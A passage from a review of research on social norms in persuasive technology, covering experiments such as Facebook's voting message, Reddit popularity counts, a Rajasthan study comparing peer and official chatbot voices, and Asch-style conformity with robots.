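The team's account of the prescribing letters is more optimistic, covering the successful English trial and similar results in Australia and New Zealand but not the later English letter that made no difference. Elsewhere the team warns against such confidence, citing a test of 54 digital programmes that encouraged people to exercise. During the four-week programmes, 45% significantly increased gym visits, but only 8% had a significant effect afterwards. Professors of public health and professional behavioural scientists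 could not predict which of three programmes would work best, and their forecasts were generally too high.

Officials can also make a norm visible without writing a message. In Sierra Leone, vaccination rates rose by 9 percentage points after children received coloured bracelets that showed they had completed a course of immunisation. Parents could see what other parents had done. Software can make any behaviour it records visible in the same way, at almost no cost.

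### Computers as tools, media and social actors

Fogg's *Persuasive Computers* (1998), an early account of the field, describes three ways a computer can influence people. As a tool, it makes something easier, as when a heart-rate monitor sounds an alarm if an exerciser's pulse leaves a chosen range. As a medium, it provides an experience, as in a museum exhibit where visitors made imaginary choices about sex and saw how these affected their risk of HIV. As a social actor, it behaves somewhat like a person. In a CD-ROM about healthy eating, a character called HB encouraged children to eat fruit and vegetables and praised them when they did.

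Fogg put norms under the social actor, whose functions include establishing norms and providing "social support or sanction". But software can also convey a norm as a medium, as when a screen reports that 70% of real classmates eat fruit every day. When HB praises a child, the approval seems to come from the program, and no group has actually given it. Fogg points out that machines have no intentions, so any intent to persuade comes from the people who make, distribute or choose them, which means that HB's approval is its designers' approval, given through a character.

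Such praise works as approval only if people respond to a computer as they would to a person. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued in the 1990s that people do this automatically, a theory known as *computers are social actors*. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of software characters that motivate users, reports, for example, that people preferred a computer that flattered them. They also cooperated more with a computer on their own colour-coded team than with one on the other team, much like the schoolboys in Tajfel's experiments.

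The best-known experiment tested politeness. Students took a lesson on a desktop computer and then rated its performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one next door. People usually judge someone more kindly when that person is the one asking, and the students did the same with the computer, rating it 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. But each group had only ten students. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports a repeat with 132 people, in which the average rating was 5.7 in both conditions.

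Heyselaar concludes that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new, and that they may stop treating chatbots this way too. This explanation is hard to test because it is unclear in advance what counts as new. Heyselaar classes a text chatbot from 2003 as no longer novel, but a voice navigation system from 2005 as novel. The original result may also have been largely chance. The published figures imply an effect size (d) of about 1.6, which is implausibly large for a difference in politeness to a machine. Alternatively, modern participants may have assumed that the two computers shared data, and so been polite to both.

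*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still expects the theory to apply to chatbots, partly because language models give much richer social cues than a desktop computer. That is reasonable, but it means the effect depends on the particular system and user, so a designer cannot assume that people will value a program's approval just because it uses friendly words.

### Norms as software features

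Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa (2009), in *Persuasive Systems Design*, thought Fogg's account was too general to build software from. They turned it into 28 design principles, in four groups of seven: support for the user's main task, dialogue, credibility and social support. They gave each principle an example requirement that a programmer could work from. They did not sort the principles by type of norm, but most of the social support principles fit a type fairly well.

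| Feature | Their example | Kind of norm |
|---|---|---|
| Social comparison | Users compare their health and smoking through instant messages | Descriptive, with feedback on the user's own record |
| Social learning | Users read one another's entries in a shared fitness journal | Descriptive |
| Social facilitation | Students see how many others are doing their homework now | Descriptive |
| Normative influence | Software brings together people with the same goal | Mainly injunctive |
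| Recognition | A website names the "stopper of the month" | Injunctive, since it shows public approval |
| Competition | Smokers try to win a prize by quitting for a month | None by itself |
| Cooperation | Software pools patients' data for analysis as a group | None by itself |
| Similarity (under dialogue) | An exercise app for teenagers uses slang names | Identity |
| Authority (under credibility) | A website quotes a government health office | Official advice, not peer approval |

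In the model, the Health Department version of the BCG advice would fall under credibility, and the version citing other ASHAs under social support. The peer's story comes closest to tailoring, one of the principles for supporting the main task. As an example of tailoring, Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa suggest showing recovering alcoholics stories similar to their own.

Their example of normative influence, however, is a program for quitting smoking that shows pictures of newborn babies whose mothers' smoking had damaged their health. The pictures might frighten or shame a smoker, but they do not convey a norm, because they do not tell the smoker what anyone else does or thinks. Developers who copy the example will build a fear appeal and may credit any success to social influence.

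The model also leaves out surveillance, which Fogg had included, because people often cannot choose whether a system observes them. This excludes the most effective element of the mailed appeals, used in the Michigan mailing that listed neighbours' voting records. Comparison and recognition can still expose people's behaviour to others, so users' consent to sharing their records matters a great deal.

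### Votes, songs, clothes and posts

Facebook ran the largest test of a social feature on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned adult users to three groups in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. One group saw a reminder to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and a counter of users who had clicked it. Another saw the same message with up to six profile pictures of friends who had clicked the button.

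| Message | Users | Clicked "I Voted" | Turnout compared with no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter and friends' faces | 60,055,176 | 20.04% | +0.39 points |
| Counter only | 611,044 | 17.96% | 0.00 points |
| None | 613,096 | No button | |

The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to measure turnout. The counter, a descriptive norm about millions of strangers, had no detectable effect on voting. Adding friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points over the counter alone, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.7 points. The faces may have worked because friends are a closer reference group, but they also showed users that friends could see who had clicked, and faces attract attention. Clicking rose by 2.08 points, about five times as much as voting, perhaps because a click is easy and visible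 to friends.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends of the people who saw it. The second estimate is less certain. It is based on a gain of 0.224 points for each close friend who received the message, and chance alone could have produced gains of up to about 0.17. Only the fifth of friendships with the most interaction had a detectable effect on voting, and many of those friends probably also met in person.

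Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, tested a similar message in the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to see the banner and posts about friends who had voted, and 73.91% among people assigned to neither. After adjusting for past voting, the gain was 0.24 percentage points (interval 0.03 to 0.44). This supports a small effect of the banner and posts combined. Because every banner could include friends' names, the experiment did not retest whether showing friends' names works better than showing a counter.

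Visible ratings can influence later ratings. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave more than 100,000 new comments on a site similar to Reddit an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. Comments that started with an upvote were more likely to receive further upvotes, and their final ratings were about 25% higher on average. Comments that started with a downvote attracted more votes of both kinds, and their final ratings were not significantly different from those of untouched comments. Users apparently joined in with praise but corrected criticism they thought unfair. Because an upvote signals approval, it is closer to an injunctive norm than a download count is.

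Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested the effect of download counts in an artificial music market with about 14,000 users and unknown songs. Some users saw no counts. The researchers divided the others among eight "worlds", each with its own running count. Counts made the popular songs more popular, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another, so its quality only partly determined its success.

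Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) analysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that the counts influenced which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Listening gave people better information, so they stopped relying on the count. Users were anonymous and had nobody to please, which also suggests that they treated the counts as information. A shop's "most popular" labels may therefore get more people to look at an item without persuading them to keep it.

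*Digital Nudging to Promote Sustainable Consumer Behavior*, by Schürmann, Helinski and colleagues, compared a norm message with simpler product information in an online fashion shop, in an experiment with 461 people. The simpler information increased sustainable choices, but people behaved less sustainably afterwards. The norm message did not increase choice of the product it promoted, only of another sustainable product. Picard and Banerjee's trend message did better on a restaurant menu, but it was not a pure norm message either.

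The most direct test on a social media feed found no clear effect of popularity counts. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's page of popular posts. Each person saw three screens of ten posts and chose one to three posts from each to read further. About half saw the numbers of comments and upvotes, and the rest saw the same posts without these counts. The researchers also rotated the posts so that each appeared at every position.

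Showing upvote counts raised the odds that a post was selected by an estimated 14% (interval −23% to +63%). But every participant had to choose posts from the same short list, so the counts could do little to raise selections overall. A more informative test is whether posts with higher counts gained selections at the expense of the others. Each extra 1,000 upvotes raised a post's odds by an estimated 0.3% (interval −0.6% to +1.2%). For two posts 10,000 upvotes apart, that interval implies between 6% lower and 13% higher odds for the post with more upvotes. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

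All the posts were among the most popular on the site, so the counts gave users little indication of which was better. Users could also see the title and often a picture, and 94% said that content influenced their choices. Participants in the music experiment had much less information to judge by. On Reddit, position mattered more than the counts. Posts in the lower half of the screen had about 40% lower odds of selection than the post at the top, yet only 4.6% of participants said that position had influenced them. Chan and colleagues had set the positions themselves, so this difference shows the effect of placement, not popularity. But on a live feed popular posts move up, so other people's choices can influence users who never look at a count.

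### What conversation adds

A conversational agent can adapt to the reader's answer, which a counter or label can't do. A health worker who doubts that 84% of her colleagues give BCG at birth could ask where the figure comes from. If she said she was new and didn't know her colleagues, the agent could cite the official guidelines instead. Fogg argues in *Persuasive Technology* that people who sense a social presence follow social rules such as taking turns, so people may also reply to an agent's question when they would only glance at a sign.

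An exchange like this should move people towards the central route, because someone who is asking questions is already paying attention. That could make a bare percentage less persuasive than it would be to a reader in a hurry. But the agent can also explain why so many colleagues act as they do, which gives people an argument for the behaviour as well as a norm.

A conversational agent also has a persona. Vonschallen and colleagues use "self-knowledge" for the role and personality an agent has to adopt, which designers can set through written instructions or further training. An agent could speak like a fellow health worker or an official, and keep doing so from one reply to the next. Unlike a sign, which can only quote a peer, an agent may come across as one, though it belongs to no reference group and has no behaviour of its own to report. Its persona can also change during a conversation,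 which users might find manipulative.

An agent can use what it learns about a user to tailor the appeal. It could tell a nurse what other nurses do, or tell someone who already knows that a behaviour is common that others approve of it. Vonschallen and colleagues describe a study in which agents that knew people's demographics and views of risk were better at changing their views of genetically modified food. They also discuss knowledge of the setting, such as upcoming events in a nursing home. However, the agent needs a true figure for each reference group it cites, and may invent one if it has none.

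This flexibility makes the effect of a norm harder to measure, because designers can guide an agent's replies only indirectly, through its instructions, training and information. The still images in the Rajasthan study avoided this problem but removed the turn-taking. If researchers let an agent reply freely, they have to check which norms it cited before they can attribute any change in behaviour to those norms.

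## What happens when a single chatbot cites norms, peers or authority?

The Rajasthan study by Wadhwa and colleagues is a good test of whether a chatbot's voice changes how people respond to the same advice, because the researchers controlled every word. The 61 health workers strongly preferred the chatbot that passed on a colleague's story, and they followed its advice even when it was wrong. They liked the health department's chatbot least and almost never followed its wrong advice.

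### The experiment

In August 2024 the first author met each ASHA individually for about 55 minutes at a health sub-centre near her home. In a pilot, the quieter women had kept silent in groups and others had conformed. The participants were 41 years old on average and had about 15 years' experience, and none had used a chatbot built on a language model.

Each woman first compared two chatbots side by side, picked the one she preferred and explained why. She then did the same with the remaining two. Each display had a name, a picture, a welcome message, a daily reminder and one question with its answer. The picture was a robot for the plain chatbot, a group of ASHAs for the peer-statistic chatbot, an ASHA holding a card with a testimony for the peer-story chatbot, and the health department's emblem for the authority chatbot.

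She then saw four images, each showing a question and one chatbot's answer, and said whether she would follow each answer. Two of the questions, such as when to give BCG, had clear answers in the official training. The other two had official answers that are hard to carry out. In one of these, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects, and the official answer is to keep counselling the family. Each question had a correct and an incorrect answer in all four voices, and about half of the answers the women saw were incorrect.

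| Chatbot | Incorrect advice about the family that objects |
|---|---|
| Plain | Stop persuading them |
| Peer statistic | 81% of ASHAs in your block accept the family's decision and stop counselling |
| Peer story | An ASHA at your health centre stopped counselling when the family resisted |
| Authority | State health department guidelines are that ASHAs should not insist if the family refuses |

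### Which chatbot the women preferred

Based on the published percentages for each pairing, the peer-story chatbot won 53 of its 61 comparisons, the peer-statistic chatbot 36, the plain chatbot 22 and the authority chatbot 11.

| Pairing | Score |
|---|---|
| Peer story against plain | 19–3 |
| Peer story against peer statistic | 16–3 |
| Peer story against authority | 18–2 |
| Peer statistic against plain | 20–0 |
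| Peer statistic against authority | 13–9 |
| Plain against authority | 19–0 |

Wadhwa and colleagues summarise these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single strength and predicts every pairing from the two strengths. The model predicts that a woman would choose the peer story over the plain chatbot 88% of the time (odds of 7.4 to 1), close to the actual 19 out of 22. It fits the other three chatbots less well. It predicts that the peer statistic would beat the plain chatbot 68% of the time, but the peer statistic won all 20 comparisons. It also predicts that the peer statistic would beat the authority chatbot about 80% of the time, but the actual share was 59%. The peer story was clearly the favourite, but the women do not seem to have ranked the others on one scale. Perhaps the authority chatbot seemed cold compared with plain information but useful compared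 with a percentage.

In the interviews, many ASHAs said they already turn to one another before a supervisor, who may be several kilometres away. Some said they could ask the peer-story chatbot about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. One woman's supervisor had scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for typing 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100, and she thought she would learn faster from a chatbot that described other people's mistakes. Another said the authority chatbot felt "like it was checking me instead of helping me".

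These reasons concern kindness and privacy as much as norms. The peer-story chatbot's messages included reassurance that a fellow ASHA had struggled with the same problem. The study had no equally warm chatbot that left out peers, so it cannot show whether the ASHAs liked their colleagues' stories, the gentle wording or both.

### How often they followed right and wrong advice

The study's main measure of whether a chatbot is safe to rely on is calibrated trust, the percentage of correct advice that people follow minus the percentage of incorrect advice that they follow. A score of 100 would mean that they followed all the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice. The authority chatbot scored 90.5 − 9.1 = 81.4 on clear questions. The peer-story chatbot scored 75.0 − 90.0 = −15.0, so the women followed its incorrect advice more often than its correct advice.

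The counts in the table reproduce the published percentages and add up to all 244 decisions.

| Chatbot | Clear questions: correct advice followed | Clear questions: incorrect advice followed | Calibrated trust | Ambiguous questions: correct advice followed | Ambiguous questions: incorrect advice followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 26.3 | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 32.4 |
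| Peer statistic | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 29.5 | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | −8.6 |
| Peer story | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | −15.0 | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | −6.2 |
| Authority | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 81.4 | 16 of 18 (88.9%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 81.8 |

Some of these groups are so small that one different answer would move a percentage by nine points, so the figures here combine the two kinds of question. The women followed between 79% and 90% of the correct advice from each chatbot. The chatbot's voice made much more difference when the advice was incorrect. They followed 2 of 25 incorrect answers from the authority chatbot (8%), 18 of 33 from the plain one (55%), 20 of 29 from the peer-statistic one (69%) and 34 of 36 from the peer-story one (94%).

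The authority and peer-story chatbots each differed from the plain chatbot by more than four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance, even allowing for each woman making several decisions. The peer-statistic chatbot differed by only 1.2 standard errors. With about 30 decisions on incorrect advice for each chatbot, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 35 points or more, so the statistic may have had a moderate effect or none. It is the only one of the four that resembles a typical descriptive norm message, and its uncertain effect is consistent with the weak average effect of such messages in other media.

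A single calibrated-trust score can mislead, because a person who follows every answer and a person who rejects every answer both score zero. On ambiguous questions, the women followed all 16 of the peer-story chatbot's incorrect answers, yet its score was higher than on clear questions (−6.2 against −15.0). The score is more informative alongside the rates at which people followed correct and incorrect answers.

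It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that following incorrect advice is worse, because an ASHA who rejects correct advice still has her training, her colleagues and her supervisor. That is usually true, but not if the advice is about a danger sign she would otherwise miss. The women rejected only 18 of 121 correct answers, too few to show whether any of the voices makes rejecting correct advice more likely.

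### Did uncertainty make the framing matter more?

The counts give little support to Wadhwa and colleagues' conclusion that the effects of framing grew stronger on the ambiguous questions. The share of incorrect advice that the women followed hardly changed for the plain chatbot (56% to 53%) or the authority chatbot (9% to 7%). For the peer story, it rose from 18 of 20 to 16 of 16, a difference of two decisions. Calibrated trust with the peer statistic fell by 38 points, which the paper reports as significant, but calculated from the counts, the fall is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual 2.

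Parts of the paper's text also disagree with its own table:

- The text gives 96.9% as the share of the peer-story chatbot's correct advice that women followed on ambiguous questions. That figure is the share of all its advice, and the share for correct advice is 93.8%.
- The text describes overreliance on the authority chatbot as increasing with ambiguity, but the women accepted one incorrect answer out of 11 on clear questions and one out of 14 on ambiguous ones.
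- The regression results for the ambiguous questions repeat those for the clear ones. They cannot be right for the peer-story chatbot, because its odds of 16 to 0 are infinite and the model could not have produced a finite estimate.
- The text puts the odds of following correct rather than incorrect ambiguous advice at nearly five times as high, but the counts give a ratio of about 3.7.

The decision counts are also slightly odd. According to the paper, each woman saw two chatbots on clear questions and the other two on ambiguous ones, which should give 61 decisions per chatbot. The percentages imply 58 each for the plain and peer-statistic chatbots and 64 each for the others, so the researchers must have departed somewhat from this plan. None of these problems affects the main result.

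### Why the official voice may have been safer

Wadhwa and colleagues think the formal tone made the women pause. One said she already knew the right answer, but the official style made her slow down and compare. The researchers liken this to prompts such as "are you sure?", which reduced overreliance on AI in other experiments.

The women still followed 90% of the authority chatbot's correct advice, slightly more than of any other chatbot's. If the formality had only made them more cautious, they should have rejected more correct advice too. They must therefore have had some way of telling correct from incorrect advice, most likely their training.

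The researchers kept the incorrect advice the same in every voice, but each voice also turned it into a different kind of claim, and some claims were easier to check than others. The authority chatbot's answer about the family that objects is a false statement about official guidelines. The women had studied those guidelines, so anyone who remembered her training could recognise the error. In the peer-story chatbot's answer, one ASHA gives up counselling a family. That could easily be true, and no training manual could disprove it.

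Both explanations can be true, since an official voice may remind a woman of her training and also give her a claim to test against it. One participant said that the authority chatbot reminded her of her training days. But the explanations lead to different predictions for questions that training does not cover. If formality itself makes people careful, the authority chatbot should still protect them. If they need something to check the claim against, the chatbot will not protect them, and its emblem may even make an error more convincing.

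One woman's reasoning suggests that the second outcome is possible. The peer-story chatbot had wrongly advised that a measles-rubella vaccine missed at nine months should not be given later. She had never heard this but thought it might be an update. She would have had at least as much reason to think so if the advice had come from the health department.

To separate the explanations, researchers could have a friendly peer cite a guideline and a formal official describe what one colleague did. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest, but did not test, something close to the first of these, a message saying that Radhika kept counselling hesitant families and that the guidelines require this too. Such a message would give readers a claim to check, but if the advice were wrong, it would have two endorsements instead of one.

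### What else differed between the chatbots

The chatbots differed in name, picture, warmth and firmness as well as in the kind of norm they cited. In the English versions, the peer-statistic chatbot answers the question about BCG in 15 words and the authority chatbot in 27. Wadhwa and colleagues mention an experiment by Naja Kollerup and others in which wording about an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity changed people's stated trust, although the medical information stayed the same. Some of the effect in Rajasthan may come from how warm or competent the chatbot seemed rather than from the norm it cited.

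The mix of questions may also have affected the results. The researchers drew questions at random from two sets of five, and their statistical models do not adjust for the question, although the incorrect answers to some were probably easier to spot than others. Because of random assignment, these differences are unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points or more, but they could have widened or narrowed them.

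Agreeing with a friendly colleague's story in an interview also has no consequences. An ASHA dealing with a real family might have reconsidered or asked another ASHA first.

The high rate of agreement with the peer story may have been reasonable. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that other ASHAs often know better than a distant official what a family will accept, so trusting them is usually sensible. But the chatbot imitates a colleague, Radhika, who does not exist. A real colleague would hear about it if her advice harmed somebody, which gives her a reason to be careful.

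Wadhwa and colleagues also suggest that their results help explain why norm messages on posters and in texts have so little effect, since these lack the relationship that a conversation can build. But their own participants saw only still images, much like a text message with a picture, and the peer story still had a large effect, perhaps because it described what a named person had done, whereas most norm messages give a percentage.

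### Choosing between a popular chatbot and a safe one

The women's dislike of the official voice matters because a chatbot can only help people who use it. But if health workers asked each chatbot 100 questions and it answered 95 correctly, then at the study's rates they would follow more correct answers from the authority chatbot than from the peer-story chatbot (about 85 versus 81) and fewer incorrect ones (about 0.4 versus 4.7).

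If the women disliked it enough to ask only 50 questions, they would follow about 43 of its correct answers and 0.2 of its incorrect ones. With the peer-story chatbot, they would follow about 39 more correct answers and 4.5 more incorrect ones. The peer-story chatbot would be the better choice unless following an incorrect answer did nearly nine times as much harm as following a correct one did good. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, because the study did not measure how much anyone would use each chatbot. The women would also already know many of the correct answers.

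Wadhwa and colleagues propose that the chatbot use peer stories with newer workers and with anyone who is only exploring a topic, then switch to the official voice, with the guideline attached, once the questions turn to doses or referrals. Their results support the switch, but the advice about newer workers fits them badly. The less experienced ASHAs followed 97.4% of the peer-story chatbot's advice, though the difference from their more experienced colleagues was not statistically significant. One newcomer found the departmental guidelines easier to follow, but even she trusted the peer-story chatbot when she was unsure of an answer, because "another ASHA here does it".

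### Earlier agents: voice assistants and an energy chatbot

Before researchers compared kinds of norm in a chatbot, some asked whether an agent's mere presence brings norms to mind. *Does Alexa Make Humans More Humane?* (2022), a Marketing Science Institute summary, describes five experiments by Iman Paul, Smaraki Mohanty and Samuel Bond. In one, people who imagined ordering food through a voice assistant called Erica were more likely to add a tip than people who read the same request on the restaurant's website. In another, people ordering groceries were more willing to round up the bill for charity when they spoke to Erica. They also reported a stronger sense that someone was present and thought somewhat more about norms.

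Erica did not cite any norm, so these results are closer to focus theory, in which a norm guides people while they are thinking about it. In a further experiment that fits this reading, people using a voice assistant were more likely to buy expensive brands that supported a charity, but the gap narrowed when the website reminded shoppers that Christmas was coming. In the last experiment, which used real money, people who had shopped by voice were more willing to donate part of their participation payment. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the effects could be small.

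Ecobot, a text chatbot that advised people on household energy, used a descriptive norm. *Delivering Green Persuasion Strategies with a Conversational Agent*, by Giudici, Crovari and colleagues, tested two versions of it in a pilot with 29 people. One version only gave feedback on energy use, while the other also set goals and compared the user with other households. Participants imagined that they had been using too much electricity, and the chatbot used invented data about their appliances.

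The two versions left people with almost identical intentions to save energy, at 4.49 out of 7 with the comparisons and goals and 4.51 without them. People felt more attached to the fuller version (4.18 against 3.66) and talked to it for longer (about 17 minutes against 12), though perhaps only because it offered more to talk about. The pilot is weak evidence about norms because it had fewer than the roughly 70 people that Giudici and colleagues calculated they needed, and because social comparison was the technique the fuller version used least. It is still an early example of people enjoying an agent more without planning to act differently.

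### Bundled nudges for sharing research data

In *Breaking Down Barriers*, Mirbabaie, Rieskamp and colleagues tested a chatbot on 60 researchers who carried out a simulated project on a website built for the study. At the end, the researchers could publish their manuscript alone, the manuscript with all their data, or nothing. Half used a simple chatbot that answered questions about the site, and the other half used one that guided them through the project with six nudges, including a preselected option to share everything.

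| What the researchers shared | Nudging chatbot | Simple chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript and all data | 14 | 9 |
| Manuscript only | 3 | 8 |

The rest shared nothing. If each group had 30 people, 47% shared all their data with the nudging chatbot and 30% with the simple one, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors. After the task, the nudged group's attitudes to sharing were 0.89 points more favourable on a 7-point scale, a significant difference.

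The experiment shows very little about the effect of the norm appeal, because the chatbot combined it with other nudges. The chatbot told people that researchers widely accept collaboration as a reason for success, but this was meant to get them to invite collaborators, not to share data. Only five people rated the usefulness of this nudge, and they rated it below the preselected option. The chatbots also differed in how much guidance they gave. Mirbabaie and colleagues suggest testing a chatbot that uses one nudge at a time.

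### Social proof against a default in an online shop

A more recent experiment isolates social proof better but has no neutral comparison group. In *Testing Nudging Strategies within Conversational Agents* (June 2025), Rüger, Janssen and colleagues asked 110 students to imagine buying a hoodie for €59.99. The students saw a screenshot of a chatbot asking them to choose between standard and more sustainable shipping. For 47 of them, the chatbot had preselected the sustainable option. The other 63 read that 76% of customers had chosen it.

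The students then rated, on a 6-point scale, how likely they were to choose standard shipping. The average was 4.48 with the preselected option and 3.66 with the 76% message, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Rüger and colleagues conclude that social proof was more effective and recommend it to online shops.

This result does not show that social proof would beat a preselected option in a real shop. Defaults work largely because people leave them alone, and the questionnaire removed most of that advantage by making students rate how likely they were to choose each kind of shipping. No group saw a chatbot without a nudge, so the 76% message may have helped, or the preselected option may have put people off. Even with the social proof message, students on average leaned slightly towards standard shipping.

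The students also rated the statement "I felt as if the chatbot had guided my decision", which Rüger and colleagues treat as a measure of perceived manipulation. The average rating was 3.89 with social proof and 3.06 with the preselected option. Students who agreed more were less likely to choose standard shipping. The researchers conclude that social proof worked partly by making people feel manipulated, and in their model this feeling accounts for about a quarter of its advantage.

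The reverse order is at least as plausible. A student persuaded by the 76% figure would naturally agree afterwards that the chatbot had guided her. The study measured both only once, after the message, so the results cannot show whether the feeling came before the choice. The statement also does not mention deception or pressure, and whether such influence amounts to manipulation is a separate, ethical question.

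### An activist avatar

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, built norms into the character of a talking avatar. They assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four avatars, to exchange messages with a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. One avatar simulated the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and its instructions emphasised collective norms, moral example and reasoned challenge. The others were a simulated Emma Watson, a beluga whale and an unnamed woman with no special persona. All the agents had the same facts about packaging.

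Before and after the conversation, participants saw four pairs of pictured products and chose either the one with more packaging or the one with less from each pair. Compared with people who had no conversation, those who talked to the Thunberg avatar chose 0.61 more low-packaging products out of four, and those who talked to the unnamed woman chose 0.40 more. The four avatars did not differ significantly. The text chatbot had no effect. A face and a voice therefore seem to have mattered more than the appeal to norms, although the experiment could have missed a modest effect of norms.

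None of the agents changed how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause. Among the 287 people who came back about two months later, only the beluga group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the group without a conversation. Participants did not buy any products in either session.

### A field trial on Reddit

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming toxic talk* that nearly all research on persuasion by generative AI has used paid participants and self-reported beliefs. Their experiment instead measured behaviour that people would have engaged in anyway. Between August 2023 and April 2024, with the agreement of moderators in seven Reddit communities, they invited users to talk to a chatbot after moderators had removed one of their comments as toxic. Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 accepted, and none were paid.

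The first stage included 396 people. Some had no conversation, and the rest talked to one of three chatbots. One had general instructions to help people see why their comment was inappropriate, and another was told to do this with stories about the harm that toxic comments cause. The third focused on community norms. Its instructions included the community's rules and suggested pointing out, for example, that most people never post toxic content, so it combined a descriptive norm with official rules.

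Foote and colleagues then compared each person's public comments from the four weeks before the removal with those from the four weeks after, using a program to score each comment for toxicity. The table compares the results for two of the chatbots with those for no conversation.

| Chatbot | Change in average toxicity, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Chance of having another comment removed, in percentage points (95% interval) |
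|---|---|---|
| Community norms (101 people) | −0.06 (−0.34 to +0.22) | +1 (−12 to +14) |
| Stories (98 people) | −0.12 (−0.41 to +0.16) | −7 (−20 to +6) |

Neither chatbot had a detectable effect, and neither did the one with general instructions. The intervals rule out a very large improvement from citing norms, but not one of 0.14 standard deviations, the unadjusted average for health messages. Detecting an effect that small would have required many times more people.

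The stories also differed from Radhika's because the chatbot had instructions to tell stories about toxic comments, not to speak as a fellow member of the community. The trial therefore tested stories as a way of making harm vivid, but did not test how persuasive a similar person would be.

Judging from the conversations, citing norms might not work in this setting partly because it can annoy users. Some reacted with irritation to stories and reminders of norms, and several found the chatbots condescending. They had just broken a rule, and the reminder came from a program that did not belong to the community. In the first stage, 29% of the conversations that went beyond the opening question included hostility, and 12% included some reflection by users on their own behaviour.

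Foote and colleagues dropped the norms and stories for a second stage with another 497 people. They also gave the chatbot a more casual tone and had it ask about online behaviour in general rather than about the removed comment. Hostility fell to 11% and reflection rose to 34%. Because they also changed the invitation, the opening question and the tone, it is unclear whether dropping the norms caused the improvement.

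Better conversations did not make people less toxic either. The second stage had no detectable effect, and people who had reflected on their conduct did not change more than those who had not. The people who had been most toxic beforehand were also the most likely to be hostile to the chatbot. Foote and colleagues suggest that those who responded well had rarely posted toxic comments to begin with, so they had little room to improve.

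## Can a group of AI agents create a norm of its own?

The chatbot on Reddit reminded people of the norms of a community it didn't belong to. Several agents in one conversation may not need to cite anyone, because their agreement can itself look like a norm. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) call a norm "computer-mediated" when software passes on what people do or think, and "computer-created" when it arises from the agents' own opinions. The message that 84% of the ASHAs in a block give BCG at birth is computer-mediated, and a sceptical reader could check the figure. A computer-created norm could come from five agents that each write "I think self-driving cars are good", which outnumber the user without making any claim about what people think.

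### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) is the classic evidence that being outnumbered affects people's answers. A student sat in a room with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch. Each person said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and in 12 of the 18 rounds all the others chose the same wrong line. People judging alone make this mistake less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students made it in 36.8% of those rounds. About a quarter of the students never gave in, and *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that roughly two-thirds of the answers under pressure were independent, which retellings tend to play down.

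Asch also varied the number of opponents. Students gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but increasing the group to as many as 15 had little further effect. Unanimity mattered more than group size. With one ally who answered correctly, students made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group, and even an ally whose answer was worse than the majority's cut the error rate to 9%.

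Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming to a group. In *informational conformity*, people take the others' answers as evidence, much as in social proof. In *normative conformity*, they want to avoid standing out. Asch's interviews suggest a third reason, since some students said they went along to avoid spoiling his results.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, still found the effect when they repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. On political questions, 38% of answers conformed.

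### Robots in place of people

Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues replaced Asch's helpers with four small humanoid robots in 2014. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots, whether the lines were easy or hard to judge. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, got the same result with 60 adults, who judged lines alone, with three people or with three robots. With only 20 adults in each group, the study could not rule out a small effect of the robots, but it did rule out one as large as the effect of people.

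Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots. They made more mistakes with the robots than alone, but only in rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. Vollmer told the journalist Bruce Bower that children may see a robot as a social character rather than a machine. The researchers also suggest that the children may have deferred to the adult who brought the robots in.

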